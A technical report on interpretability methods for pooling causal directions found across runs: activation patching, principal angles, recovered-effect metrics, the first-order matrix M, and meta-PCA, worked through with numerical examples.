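# Finding One Shared Causal Subspace When Runs Place a Feature Differently

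## How one feature can point in different directions in different runs

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output by studying the numbers it computes along the way. They often find a direction, which is a line through the space of those numbers along which some feature of the text varies, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Moving the numbers along the line changes the output to match. When researchers repeat the work on other prompts, on a second network trained from another random start, or with only a new random start for the search itself, they often get a different line, which may be a few degrees from the first or perpendicular to it. A shared causal subspace is one small set of directions that works for all the repetitions. In each one, replacing the part of the network's numbers that lies in the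 subspace changes the output as the feature should. Whether such a subspace exists depends on why the repetitions disagreed.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A transformer language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a fixed-length vector called an activation, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The most studied activations belong to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. One residual vector therefore holds many pieces of information, and no single entry need correspond to any of them.

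According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction, a unit vector d in activation space. The dot product of d with an activation then measures how much of the concept is present. The simplest way to find d is to average the activations over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that express its opposite. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features*. Some features need more than one direction. The days of the week, for instance, can lie on a circle, which takes two directions to describe. In general, then, a feature is represented by a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of a few directions, and the subspace's rank is the number of independent directions in it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature simply as a subspace and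 treat whether it means anything to a human as a separate, empirical question.

### Swapping part of an activation

English speakers expect "is" after "The key" and "are" after "The keys". To find where a network represents this difference in grammatical number, a researcher runs it on a base input ("The key") and a source input ("The keys") and stores the activations b and s from the same layer and position. The researcher then runs the base input again, replacing all or part of b with the corresponding part of s. If the network now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", the replaced part carried the subject's number. This is an interchange intervention, which most researchers also call activation patching. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) used sentence openings with a singular subject as base inputs and the same openings with a plural subject as source inputs. It measured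 interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sentences on which the plural verb marker became more probable than the singular one.

Replacing the entire activation, or whole-state patching, involves no learning. To test a subspace, one replaces only the component that lies in it. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, then, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write it in slightly different notation, the new activation is

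b + PPᵀ(s − b),

which for a single direction d reduces to b + (d·s − d·b)d. Suppose the coordinate along d is −3 for "The key" and +4 for "The keys". The intervention sets it to +4 and leaves everything perpendicular to d as it was. Swapping one neuron is the special case in which d points along a coordinate axis.

Similar interventions work well on the number feature. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single axis for it in each of six language models. He reflected the activation through the axis instead of swapping, which turns a singular coordinate into a plural one. On "The key next to the cabinets", this cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, pushed the activations of BERT,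 an older language model, to the far side of an eight-dimensional number subspace. Before the intervention, the model chose the right verb form 91.7% of the time; afterward, it chose the wrong one 84.6% of the time. As a control, they applied the same push to words other than nouns and verbs. Pushing along the number subspace did not harm the model's predictions, while pushing along random eight-dimensional subspaces multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average.

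Hao and Linzen also repeated the experiment on 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starts and got similar results, but this doesn't show whether the 25 subspaces are related.

### Four kinds of run

A run, here, is one of the repetitions whose results a researcher wants to combine. The word covers four different things.

- Different prompts in one network. The weights stay fixed and the text changes, for example from open-ended questions to multiple-choice ones.
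- Different training seeds of the network. The seed sets the random initial weights, so each seed yields a new network, as with the 25 copies of BERT.
- Different seeds of a sparse dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Retraining it on the same activations changes part of the dictionary: among the 96 dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), many entries came back nearly every time and a smaller group almost never.
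- Different seeds of a subspace search. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds P by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swap produces the predicted output, and the descent has to start somewhere. A second starting point may lead it to a different subspace.

Changing the prompts, dictionary seed or search seed does not change the network. Its activations stay in one coordinate system, so entry 17 of the vector means the same in every run, and directions can be compared or averaged. Changing the training seed can change the coordinate system. If we rotate every vector that a trained network's layers write into the residual stream, and have every layer undo the rotation when it reads, every direction moves but the outputs stay the same, provided the scaling constants of the normalisation steps have been absorbed into the neighbouring weights. Training rewards only outputs, so it does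 not favour one of these rotated versions over another, and McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that separately trained networks do differ by what looks like a random rotation. A direction from one network therefore has no meaning in another until someone works out the map between them.

### Cosines, principal angles and chance

Researchers usually compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. When the sign of a direction is arbitrary, as with a one-dimensional subspace, they take the absolute value.

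Whether a cosine is low depends on the dimension of the space. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in absolute value, which is about 0.04 in 512 dimensions and less than 0.02 in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B. A cosine of 0.3 in 512 dimensions is therefore almost seven times the chance level, even though the corresponding angle of 73 degrees looks close to perpendicular. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) measured a similar baseline of 0.045 to 0.065 for random directions, while sets of directions from independent optimisations matched at a mean cosine of 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the language model.

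For subspaces, the corresponding quantities are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on, for as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Two planes in three-dimensional space always meet in a line, so their first principal angle is 0 even if the second is large. Two subspaces can therefore share some directions exactly and differ in others, which an average of the angles would hide. If the columns of P and Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles.

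Chance agreement also grows with rank, so only random subspaces of the same rank make a fair baseline. For two random subspaces of rank k in n dimensions, the typical cosine of a principal angle is √(k/n). With k = 8 and n = 512 this is 0.125, and the smallest angle has a cosine of about 0.22.

Schiffman trained his smallest networks, three one-layer transformers, on the same simple prediction task with different random seeds. From each he extracted a three-dimensional subspace of its 64-dimensional activations. Keeping only that subspace preserved accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The principal angles between the three subspaces ranged from 75 to 90 degrees, so the subspaces were no closer than unrelated ones would be (for random subspaces of this size, the typical cosine is about √(3/64), or 77 degrees). Yet on the same inputs, the activations within the subspaces matched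 almost perfectly after a linear change of coordinates, with a mean correlation near 0.99. Here the angles reflect the networks' arbitrary coordinates and carry no information about the feature.

### Three explanations of disagreement

Angles between directions are meaningful within one network. Directions from different runs of that network may differ because they are noisy estimates of one true direction, because they are different directions in one small shared subspace, or because the runs use different mechanisms.

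If noise is the cause, each run yields the true direction plus a random error, which shrinks as the run uses more data. For estimates from n examples, the expected cosine between two runs is roughly 1/(1 + c/n), where c is the ratio of noise to signal for a single example. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions computed from 8 stories for each side of a concept had cosines of only 0.39 to 0.47, which puts c between 9 and 12.5. The formula then predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches what they measured. Two halves with 500 stories a side agreed at 0.994 or better, above the predicted 0.98, but each half kept every story with its opposite, written from the same premise, which cancels some of the noise. Even the directions from 8 stories ranked a story expressing the concept above one expressing its opposite 81 to 93% of the time. In a swap, a direction whose cosine with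 the true one is r moves the true coordinate by r² of the full distance, if the two activations differ only along the true direction. If noise is the cause, any run's direction should therefore work in any other run, only more weakly.

Repeating the estimate within a single run gives a noise floor. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated each direction from 32 harmful prompts that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. Directions from repeated samples of one category of prompt typically agreed at 0.95 or better. Agreement between categories was systematically lower, so noise alone cannot explain why the categories differ.

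When runs share a small subspace, the cosine between the directions found in two runs can take any value, even 0, and more data does not raise it. But as runs accumulate, the number of independent directions among them stops growing, and subspaces of sufficient rank from different runs have principal angles near 0. Swapping the whole subspace works in every run, while swapping along one run's direction may have only part of the effect in another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Qwen2.5-7B. To decide which of two numbers is larger, the model places them along two nearly perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, in one plane. Moving the activation along αv₁ − βv₂, for any α > 0 and β ≥ 0, changes the probability that the model names the first number as the larger. Two searches for "the first number is larger" could therefore return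 causal directions almost 90 degrees apart.

Changing the prompt format also seems to shift concept directions mostly within a few dimensions. When Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in different formats, the concept directions shifted slightly, with average cosines between 0.90 and 0.98. Ten dimensions accounted for 71 to 75% of the shift's total squared length across all concepts, compared with the 0.2 to 0.3% expected from an unstructured shift.

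If the runs use different mechanisms, cosines and principal angles should be near chance, each additional run should add new directions, and a part that works in its own run should fail in the others. Mechanisms can also differ within one network. The DAS experiments in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) indicate that, when summing three numbers, the smallest GPT-2 represents different quantities at the same layer for different inputs.

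The angle between two vectors can be misleading about whether they come from different mechanisms. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built vectors for relations such as "opposite of" by adding up the outputs of the few attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between token positions) with the largest causal effect. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular, yet patching activations from one format into the other showed that the same heads mattered. The vectors encoded the prompt format as well as the relation. Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to an open-ended prompt, for instance, mostly made an opening bracket more likely.

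Swapping between runs is the more direct test. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained DAS separately on questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain addition in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved activations from one task to another within the two tasks' combined subspaces. When they moved the activation from "What is six months after August?" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. Over 60% of such swaps gave the predicted sum, counting cases where the model added 100 to it. The four separate searches had therefore identified the same adding mechanism. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the same test to sort individual inputs into clusters, treating two inputs as interchangeable only if the swap succeeds in both directions.

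A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may have missed the right subspace. Joshi and colleagues stress that even a successful swap supports a claim only about the tested inputs and does not show that the subspace is the only one that would have worked.

### Methods for combining runs

The simplest way to pool runs is to average their directions. Meta-PCA applies principal component analysis to the directions from separate runs and keeps the axes along which they vary most. Canonical correlation analysis finds combinations of activation coordinates in two runs that rise and fall together over the same inputs. Pooled-gradient methods collect from all runs the directions to which the output is most sensitive. DAS can train one subspace on swaps from many prompts at once. With sparse dictionaries, one can match entries between seeds or compare the subspaces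 that groups of entries span. For separately trained networks, a Procrustes rotation maps one network's activations onto another's with the least squared error. Model Alignment Search trains one rotation per network so that a causal subspace can be transferred between them.

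## Measuring how much causal effect a subspace carries

These methods optimise different things. Meta-PCA, for example, captures variance, while DAS usually raises the probability of an answer. To compare the resulting subspaces, researchers swap each one in the same way and measure how much of the network's own effect it reproduces. This requires a unit for changes in the output and a reference for the effect the network produces without any learned subspace.

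### Log odds and the total effect

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, or their log odds. Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as their unit. With "The key" as the base input and "The keys" as the source input, the output measure is

z = logit("are") − logit("is").

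z is 0 when the two verbs are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "are" by about 2.7. The total effect T is z on the source input minus z on the base input. If z is −4 for "The key" and +6 for "The keys", then T = 10, and a swap that raises z from −4 to +1 has half the total effect. Schiffman's reflection of the number axis in "The key next to the cabinets" moved z by about 6.5.

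*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) scores interventions on 29 linguistic tasks by the same change in z, which it calls the log odds-ratio. One of its pairs is "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". Both contain the distracting plural noun "senators", so T measures only the effect of the subject's number.

Probabilities are a less even unit than logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that each part of a transformer shifts the logits by roughly fixed amounts when it adds to the residual stream. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of unit can therefore change which parts of a network look important. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured where GPT-2 XL recalls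 facts, the last token of the subject stood out much more in probabilities than in logit differences.

Log odds also have a weakness. They depend on only two tokens, so a swap that only damages the network, making all tokens about equally likely, would move z from −4 to 0 in the example above, which counts as 40% of the total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately.

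### Whole-state patching as the reference

The reference is G, the effect on z of patching the whole state at the same site, meaning the same layer and token position or a set of these. Whole-state patching involves no learning, so G reflects only what the network computes at that site. In causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that traces how a cause produces its effect, G is the indirect effect of the input through the site. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) expresses both total and indirect effects in terms of interchange interventions.

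At some sites, G equals T. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut and describe two kinds. One is all token positions of a single layer, if the two inputs have the same length and line up token by token. The other is the readout, the last layer's output at the last position, from which the network computes its prediction. Everything after a complete cut depends on the input only through the activations there, so setting them to their source values makes the network produce the source run's output.

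Most experiments instead patch a single position in a middle layer. This is a partial cut, because the output also depends on other positions, which keep their base values. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of a movie review whose sentiment depends on an adjective and a verb ("sweet" and "cherished", or "vile" and "hated"). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. G can also exceed T at a partial cut. In Pythia-410m, patching both words at layer 14 restored 120.3% of the total effect, so a mixture of base and source activations moved the answer further than the source input did.

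Complete cuts also allow a quick test of the code, since patching the whole state there must give exactly T. It is easy to intervene in the wrong place without noticing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that was supposed to switch off single attention heads in GPT-2 but acted after the layer had already mixed the heads' outputs. The measured importance of the 144 heads correlated at only 0.057 with the correct values, and the two lists of the top five heads did not overlap.

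### The recovered fraction

If swapping a subspace has effect e, the subspace recovers a fraction e/G of what the site transmits. For example, if e = 4, G = 5 and the total effect T is 10, the subspace recovers 80% of what the site transmits but only 40% of the total effect. At a complete cut, G = T, so the two fractions are equal.

Researchers usually average the effects over all test pairs before dividing, because averaging each pair's fraction would give enormous weight to pairs with a reference effect near zero. For example, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average gain from an intervention by the average gain from replacing the last token's whole activation after every remaining layer. A value of 0 means no average change, and a negative value means the output moved toward the wrong answer. Values can exceed 1 because the gain from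 replacing the whole activation is a reference, not an upper limit.

### What interchange intervention accuracy leaves out

Many papers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, describes it as the proportion of interchange interventions that have the same effect in the network as in the causal hypothesis. When there are two possible answers, a swap counts as a success if it raises z above 0.

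Suppose again that z is −4 on the base input and +6 on the source input. A swap that moves z by 3.9 fails, while swaps that move it by 4.1, 10 or 20 all succeed. If all pairs were like this one, a subspace carrying 41% of the total effect would have an IIA of 100%, the same as whole-state patching at a complete cut, and a subspace carrying 39% would have an IIA of 0%. Tanyel and Ayvaz found differences that IIA does not detect at 322 sites in six small language models, where a trained direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching although both gave the right answer on every test pair.

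Accuracy has the same problem when researchers remove parts of a network. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small completed a copying task correctly 99.5% of the time and an arithmetic task 0% of the time. Removing an attention head could not lower the arithmetic score, and it could make the network much less confident on the copying task without changing its answers. The log probability of the correct answer could still change on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic.

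A thresholded metric such as IIA is useful for testing whether the answer changes at all, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy a reasonable choice for confirming a finished hypothesis. Comparing how much causal effect two subspaces carry requires the recovered fraction as well as IIA.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Putting a subspace's source value into the base run, with the rest of the activation unchanged, tests whether the subspace is sufficient to produce the source answer. The subspace is necessary if the network cannot produce that answer without it. To test necessity, researchers run the source input and either give the subspace its base value or remove the subspace by replacing the activation h with h − PPᵀh.

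Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two logic gates. If component C is active only when both A and B are, each is necessary but not sufficient, so restoring one alone does nothing, while disrupting either breaks the behaviour. If C is active when at least one of them is, restoring either is enough, and disrupting only one has no effect. Transformers contain gates of the second kind. Some attention heads take over when others fail, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified single-block model that neither necessity nor sufficiency bounds the other. When several components each carry enough of the difference to change the answer, patching any one of them changes it, but deleting one may not change it.

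Removal may also fail to erase the feature, a problem that swapping avoids. A common procedure is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and then remove the direction of its weights. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after the removal and found it as accurate as the first in every case he checked. His two-dimensional example shows why. If a network stores a binary value y twice, as (y, y), a probe may use only the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read the value perfectly. The network then fails if later layers use the first entry, even though the information is still there, but its output doesn't change if they use the second, even though the network may need the information.

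Jiang's remedy is to remove one probe direction after another until a new probe does no better than chance, and then to remove the whole subspace at once. He tested small networks on two tasks, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones and computing the result of a series of permutations. Removing single directions had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. In the tenth, one trained network lost no accuracy when 23 directions were removed, although a new probe was then correct only 51.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. That network evidently did not need a linearly readable copy of the feature at that layer.

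### Random subspaces of the same rank

Any large enough subspace will carry some of the effect. A random subspace of rank k in n dimensions contains, on average, k/n of the squared length of the change in the activation. If the output responds roughly linearly, swapping the subspace recovers k/n of G on average. For rank 8 in 768 dimensions, k/n is about 1%, and for rank 100 in 128 dimensions it is about 78%. A recovered fraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much random subspaces of the same rank recover.

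For a single direction, the chance level is close to zero. In the nine language models Arora and colleagues tested, swapping along a random direction scored between 0.01 and 0.05 in log odds, while DAS scored between 3.9 and 10.7.

Removing a random subspace can do much more harm, because it deletes whatever else the network needs from those directions. In Jiang's networks, tracking how deeply brackets were nested required a subspace so large that his procedure stopped at its limit of 100 out of 128 dimensions. Removing that subspace eliminated 93% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, but removing a random subspace of the same rank eliminated 59%. The difference was much clearer at rank 32, where the losses were 83% and 4%. On the other two tasks, removing a random subspace caused a loss of at most 4%, even at the full size.

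The control can also reverse a conclusion. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined transformers in which a probe could read a distance between brackets from the activations. Removing the probe's subspace at ranks 2, 4 and 8 did not change the network's behaviour, but removing random subspaces of the same rank substantially reduced accuracy, so the probe had found directions that the network used less than average.

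A random control needs more than equal rank, because a random direction usually captures much less of the activations' variation than a chosen one. Jiang therefore also removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and this never reduced above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4%. A single random draw can also be unusual. Huang, who tested heads instead of subspaces, chose the five heads that mattered most on one half of the data and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five on the other half. She removed one head at a time and averaged the drop in log probability over each set. The average was 0.412 for the selected heads and between −0.033 and 0.113 for 90% of the random sets. This result did not show that the heads were specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by more than it did for most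 random sets, but in a larger repetition the difference was indistinguishable from chance.

### The matrix M

For swaps, Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the range of effects that any subspace can have, without having to train one first. Their derivation is first-order, meaning it treats the output as a linear function of the change to the activation.

Take one pair of inputs, and let Δ = s − b be the difference between the source and base activations at one site. Let w be the gradient of z with respect to the activation, which gives the rate at which z changes when each entry of the activation changes. They compute it halfway between b and s. Adding a vector v to the base activation then changes z by about w·v. Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Swapping along a direction d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

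e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

A direction thus has an effect only if the output depends on it and the two inputs differ along it. Averaged over all pairs, the product becomes dᵀMd, where

M = ½(E[wΔᵀ] + E[Δwᵀ])

and E stands for the average. M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to e(d), and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ with perpendicular eigenvectors. To first order, the mean effects are as follows.

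- A direction d has the effect dᵀMd. This can take any value from λₙ to λ₁, and the eigenvector of λ₁ gives the largest.
- A subspace P of rank k has the effect trace(PᵀMP), which lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest.
- Whole-state patching has the effect trace(M), the sum of all the eigenvalues.

If several perpendicular subspaces together fill the whole space, their effects add up to G, the effect of the whole activation. Some of these effects can be negative, so the effect of one subspace can be larger than G.

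The sum also connects sufficiency with necessity. Giving a subspace its base value in the source run produces the same activation at the site as giving everything outside the subspace its source value in the base run. At a complete cut, the first swap therefore removes T minus the effect of the second. To first order, that difference equals the subspace's own effect e, so the tests of sufficiency and necessity agree. The linear approximation fails for the logic gates, where the two effects sum to 2T if either part is enough and to 0 if both are needed. Measuring both swaps shows how strongly a subspace interacts with the rest of the activation.

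If a subspace contains the difference Δ for every pair, swapping it is exactly equivalent to whole-state patching. A subspace of rank 100 can always contain the differences of 100 pairs, so full recovery on the pairs used to construct the subspace is uninformative unless the rank is much smaller than the number of pairs, and the test should use new pairs.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

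Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. The inputs differ only along the first coordinate, Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends equally on both, w = (1, 1). Then

M = [1, ½; ½, 0],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its trace is 1, so whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Swapping along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs actually differ, also gives 1. The eigenvalues are (1 ± √2)/2, or 1.207 and −0.207. The best direction is d = (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w, and its effect is 1.207.

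The extra 0.207 comes from the second coordinate. Swapping along d adds (d·Δ)d = (0.854, 0.354) to the activation, which changes the second coordinate even though it is the same for both inputs. Since the output depends on the sum of the coordinates, it rises by 0.854 + 0.354 = 1.207. Swapping along the perpendicular direction as well would add the remaining (0.146, −0.354), lowering the output by 0.207 and restoring the second coordinate. The direction with the largest effect is therefore not the feature's direction.

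If w is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the only coordinate in which the inputs differ, so whole-state patching has no effect. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w still has an effect of ½. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had described this kind of illusion earlier. The direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. Because the disconnected part differs, the swap changes the dormant part, which changes the output.

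How much a single direction can exceed the whole depends on an angle. Suppose that the gradients of all pairs point along one line, as they nearly do at the readout when every pair contrasts the same two answers. Let θ be the angle between this line, oriented so that θ is less than 90 degrees, and the average change in the activation, with each pair weighted by its signed gradient. Then, to first order,

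(largest effect of one direction) / (effect of the whole) = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1 at 0 degrees, 1.207 at 45 (as in the example), 1.5 at 60 and 3.38 at 80. The average change and the gradient direction each recover exactly the whole effect, and every direction between them recovers more. A search that rewards larger effects will favour those in-between directions, so a recovered fraction above 1 is not evidence that the search has isolated the feature more cleanly.

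In this situation, a subspace of higher rank has the same maximum effect as a single direction. But rank can matter a great deal when gradients differ between pairs. Take one pair with w = Δ = (1, 0) and another with w = Δ = (0, 1). M is then half the identity matrix, so patching the whole state has a mean effect of 1, while patching along any one direction has a mean effect of ½. Recovering the full effect requires both dimensions, which is also why rank matters when researchers pool runs.

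### Assumptions and limits

The derivation assumes that z is a three times continuously differentiable function of the activation throughout the ball whose diameter runs from b to s. Every activation that a subspace swap can produce lies on the surface of this ball. The formulas also require an orthogonal projection such as PPᵀ. The entries of a sparse dictionary are generally not perpendicular, so their separate effects need not add up to G.

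For whole-state patching, the error is third-order in Δ, because computing the gradient at the midpoint cancels the second-order term. Subspace swaps keep a second-order error, but at the readout it cancels on average if the test set also includes every pair with base and source exchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked all the first-order statements with the proof checker Lean.

In thirteen language models, the trace of M at the readout typically differed from T by 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. The approximation was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits by passing each logit o through 30·tanh(o/30). The best direction had a larger effect than λ₁, the predicted maximum, in 47 of 71 tasks with this limit and in none without it.

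Inside the network, attention is the main source of error. How much one token position attends to another depends exponentially on a score. Raising an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.5 requires the score to rise by about 4.6, but a straight line from the starting point would predict a weight of only 0.06 after that rise. A learned direction can raise the score this far even where whole-state patching barely changes it. Of the 18,221 sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside six small models, 4,894 had at least one trained direction with an effect above the predicted maximum, mostly because of attention. The recovered fraction can still be measured at these sites, since e and G come from running the network and not from its gradients, but M is no longer a reliable upper limit for it.

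## Averaging directions and meta-PCA

Unlike the matrix M, the simplest ways of pooling runs do not use the output. One is to average the runs' directions. Another is to run principal component analysis (PCA) on the activations from all runs together, and a third, meta-PCA, is to run PCA on the runs' directions. All three are quick to compute, and because they do not use the output, they cannot favour in-between directions that have more effect than the whole activation. But they need a common coordinate system, so they do not suit separately trained networks.

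### Averaging the directions

For m runs with unit directions d₁, …, dₘ, the average is

a = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)/m,

which one rescales to length 1 before swapping along it. If the runs differ only through noise, averaging works about as well as repeating the search on all their data. Suppose any two runs' directions have a cosine of ρ. The average then has a cosine r with the true direction, where

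r² = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from 8 stories per side had pairwise cosines of about 0.43. By this formula, swapping along one of them would move the true coordinate 43% of the way, and swapping along the average of five would move it 79% of the way. The noise formula predicts the same 79% for a single direction computed from 40 stories.

Before rescaling, the length of a roughly measures how much the directions agree. It is 1 if they all coincide and about 1/√m (0.45 for five runs) if they are unrelated.

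Averaging has two weaknesses: it always returns a single direction, even if the runs share a plane, and it depends on the sign of each direction. A difference of means points from one meaning to its opposite, so its sign carries information. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and software may return either d or −d. Averaging d with −d gives zero, although both describe the same line.

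### PCA on all activations together

PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a data set varies most. It subtracts the mean, computes the covariance matrix and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Pooled PCA applies this to the activations from all runs at once, so it doesn't need labels or a direction from each run.

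If every run contributes equally many activations, the pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within runs + covariance of the run means.

Differences between the runs' mean activations can dominate the PCA. If one run uses English prose and another Python code, the first component may reflect only that difference in format. Subtracting each run's mean beforehand prevents this, but it also removes the feature if the feature is constant within each run, for example if one run has only singular subjects and the other only plural ones.

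Scale also matters, because a run whose activations vary twice as widely as another's counts four times as much in the average covariance. *DecodeShare* (2026) addresses this problem while searching for directions that a language model uses in many tasks. It runs one PCA on activations collected while the model generates its answers, then computes how much of each task's variance each component accounts for. It keeps the components whose share passes a threshold across tasks, so large activations in a single task are not enough for a component to be kept.

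The choice of what to average and what to subtract determines which feature the components describe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks for directions that change when a problem is translated. One of its methods averages all activations in each of eleven languages and factorises the eleven averages, which leaves at most ten directions that distinguish the languages. Another subtracts each problem's mean over its translations and finds the main directions in what remains. This removes the content that the translations share and is not limited to ten directions.

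### The meta-PCA algorithm

Meta-PCA starts from the directions or subspaces that the runs have already produced.

1. For each run i, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace and make them the columns of a matrix Vᵢ. If the run found only one direction, Vᵢ is dᵢ.
2. Average the projectors: A = (1/m)(V₁V₁ᵀ + … + VₘVₘᵀ).
3. Keep the eigenvectors of A with the k largest eigenvalues.

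One can find the eigenvectors of A without storing the matrix, which would have almost 13 million entries for Qwen2.5-7B, by placing the matrices Vᵢ side by side, dividing by √m and computing a singular value decomposition. The left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of A, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. This is PCA on the directions without subtracting their mean.

For a unit vector u, the squared cosine of the angle between u and run i's subspace is |Vᵢᵀu|² = uᵀVᵢVᵢᵀu. Its average over the runs is uᵀAu, which is largest when u is the top eigenvector of A. For a subspace with basis U, trace(UᵀAU) is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between U and a run's subspace, averaged over the runs. The top k eigenvectors maximise this trace among all subspaces of rank k, for the same reason that the top eigenvectors of M maximise the effect of a swap.

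An eigenvalue of A is therefore an average squared cosine. It is 1 only if the eigenvector lies in every run's subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them. The sign of a direction no longer matters, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, and neither does the choice of basis within a run's subspace.

The statistician W. J. Krzanowski arrived at this eigenvalue problem in 1979 while comparing principal components of the same variables in two groups of individuals. He also outlined an extension to more than two groups. *An Approximate Test for Common Principal Component Subspaces in Two Groups* (Fujioka, 1993) shows that his measure of similarity is the sum of the squared cosines between each leading component of one group and each leading component of the other.

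This report borrows the name meta-PCA from genomics, where researchers combine studies that measured the same genes in different samples. Kang and Tseng's R package *MetaPCA* offers one method that maximises eigenvalues and one that minimises angles, and the second corresponds to the algorithm above. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2018) published the approach as *Meta-analytic principal component analysis in integrative omics application*. Biologists have also used the name for other procedures. For example, *Data-driven approach to integrating genomic and behavioral preclinical traumatic brain injury research* runs a second PCA on each subject's scores from earlier PCAs. Interpretability researchers also run PCA on sets of directions, but they do not seem to call it meta-PCA.

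### Three directions in a plane

Suppose three runs in a three-dimensional space return directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in one plane:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866, 0), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866, 0).

Their average is (0.333, 0.577, 0), which has length 2/3 and points at 60 degrees, along d₂. If the software had returned −d₃ instead of d₃, the average would point at 0 degrees. Flipping only d₁ would make it point at 120 degrees, and flipping only d₂ would make it the zero vector.

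Aligning the signs first does not help, because the average then always lies along the direction of the run we chose as the reference. If we flip the other directions as needed so that each has a positive cosine with d₁, the average lies along d₁, and aligning them with d₃ instead gives an average along d₃.

The average projector is

A = [½, 0, 0; 0, ½, 0; 0, 0, 0],

with eigenvalues ½, ½ and 0, whatever the signs. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue ½ span the plane, so meta-PCA with k = 2 recovers it exactly. With k = 1, the answer would be arbitrary, because every direction in the plane has the same average squared cosine with the three runs.

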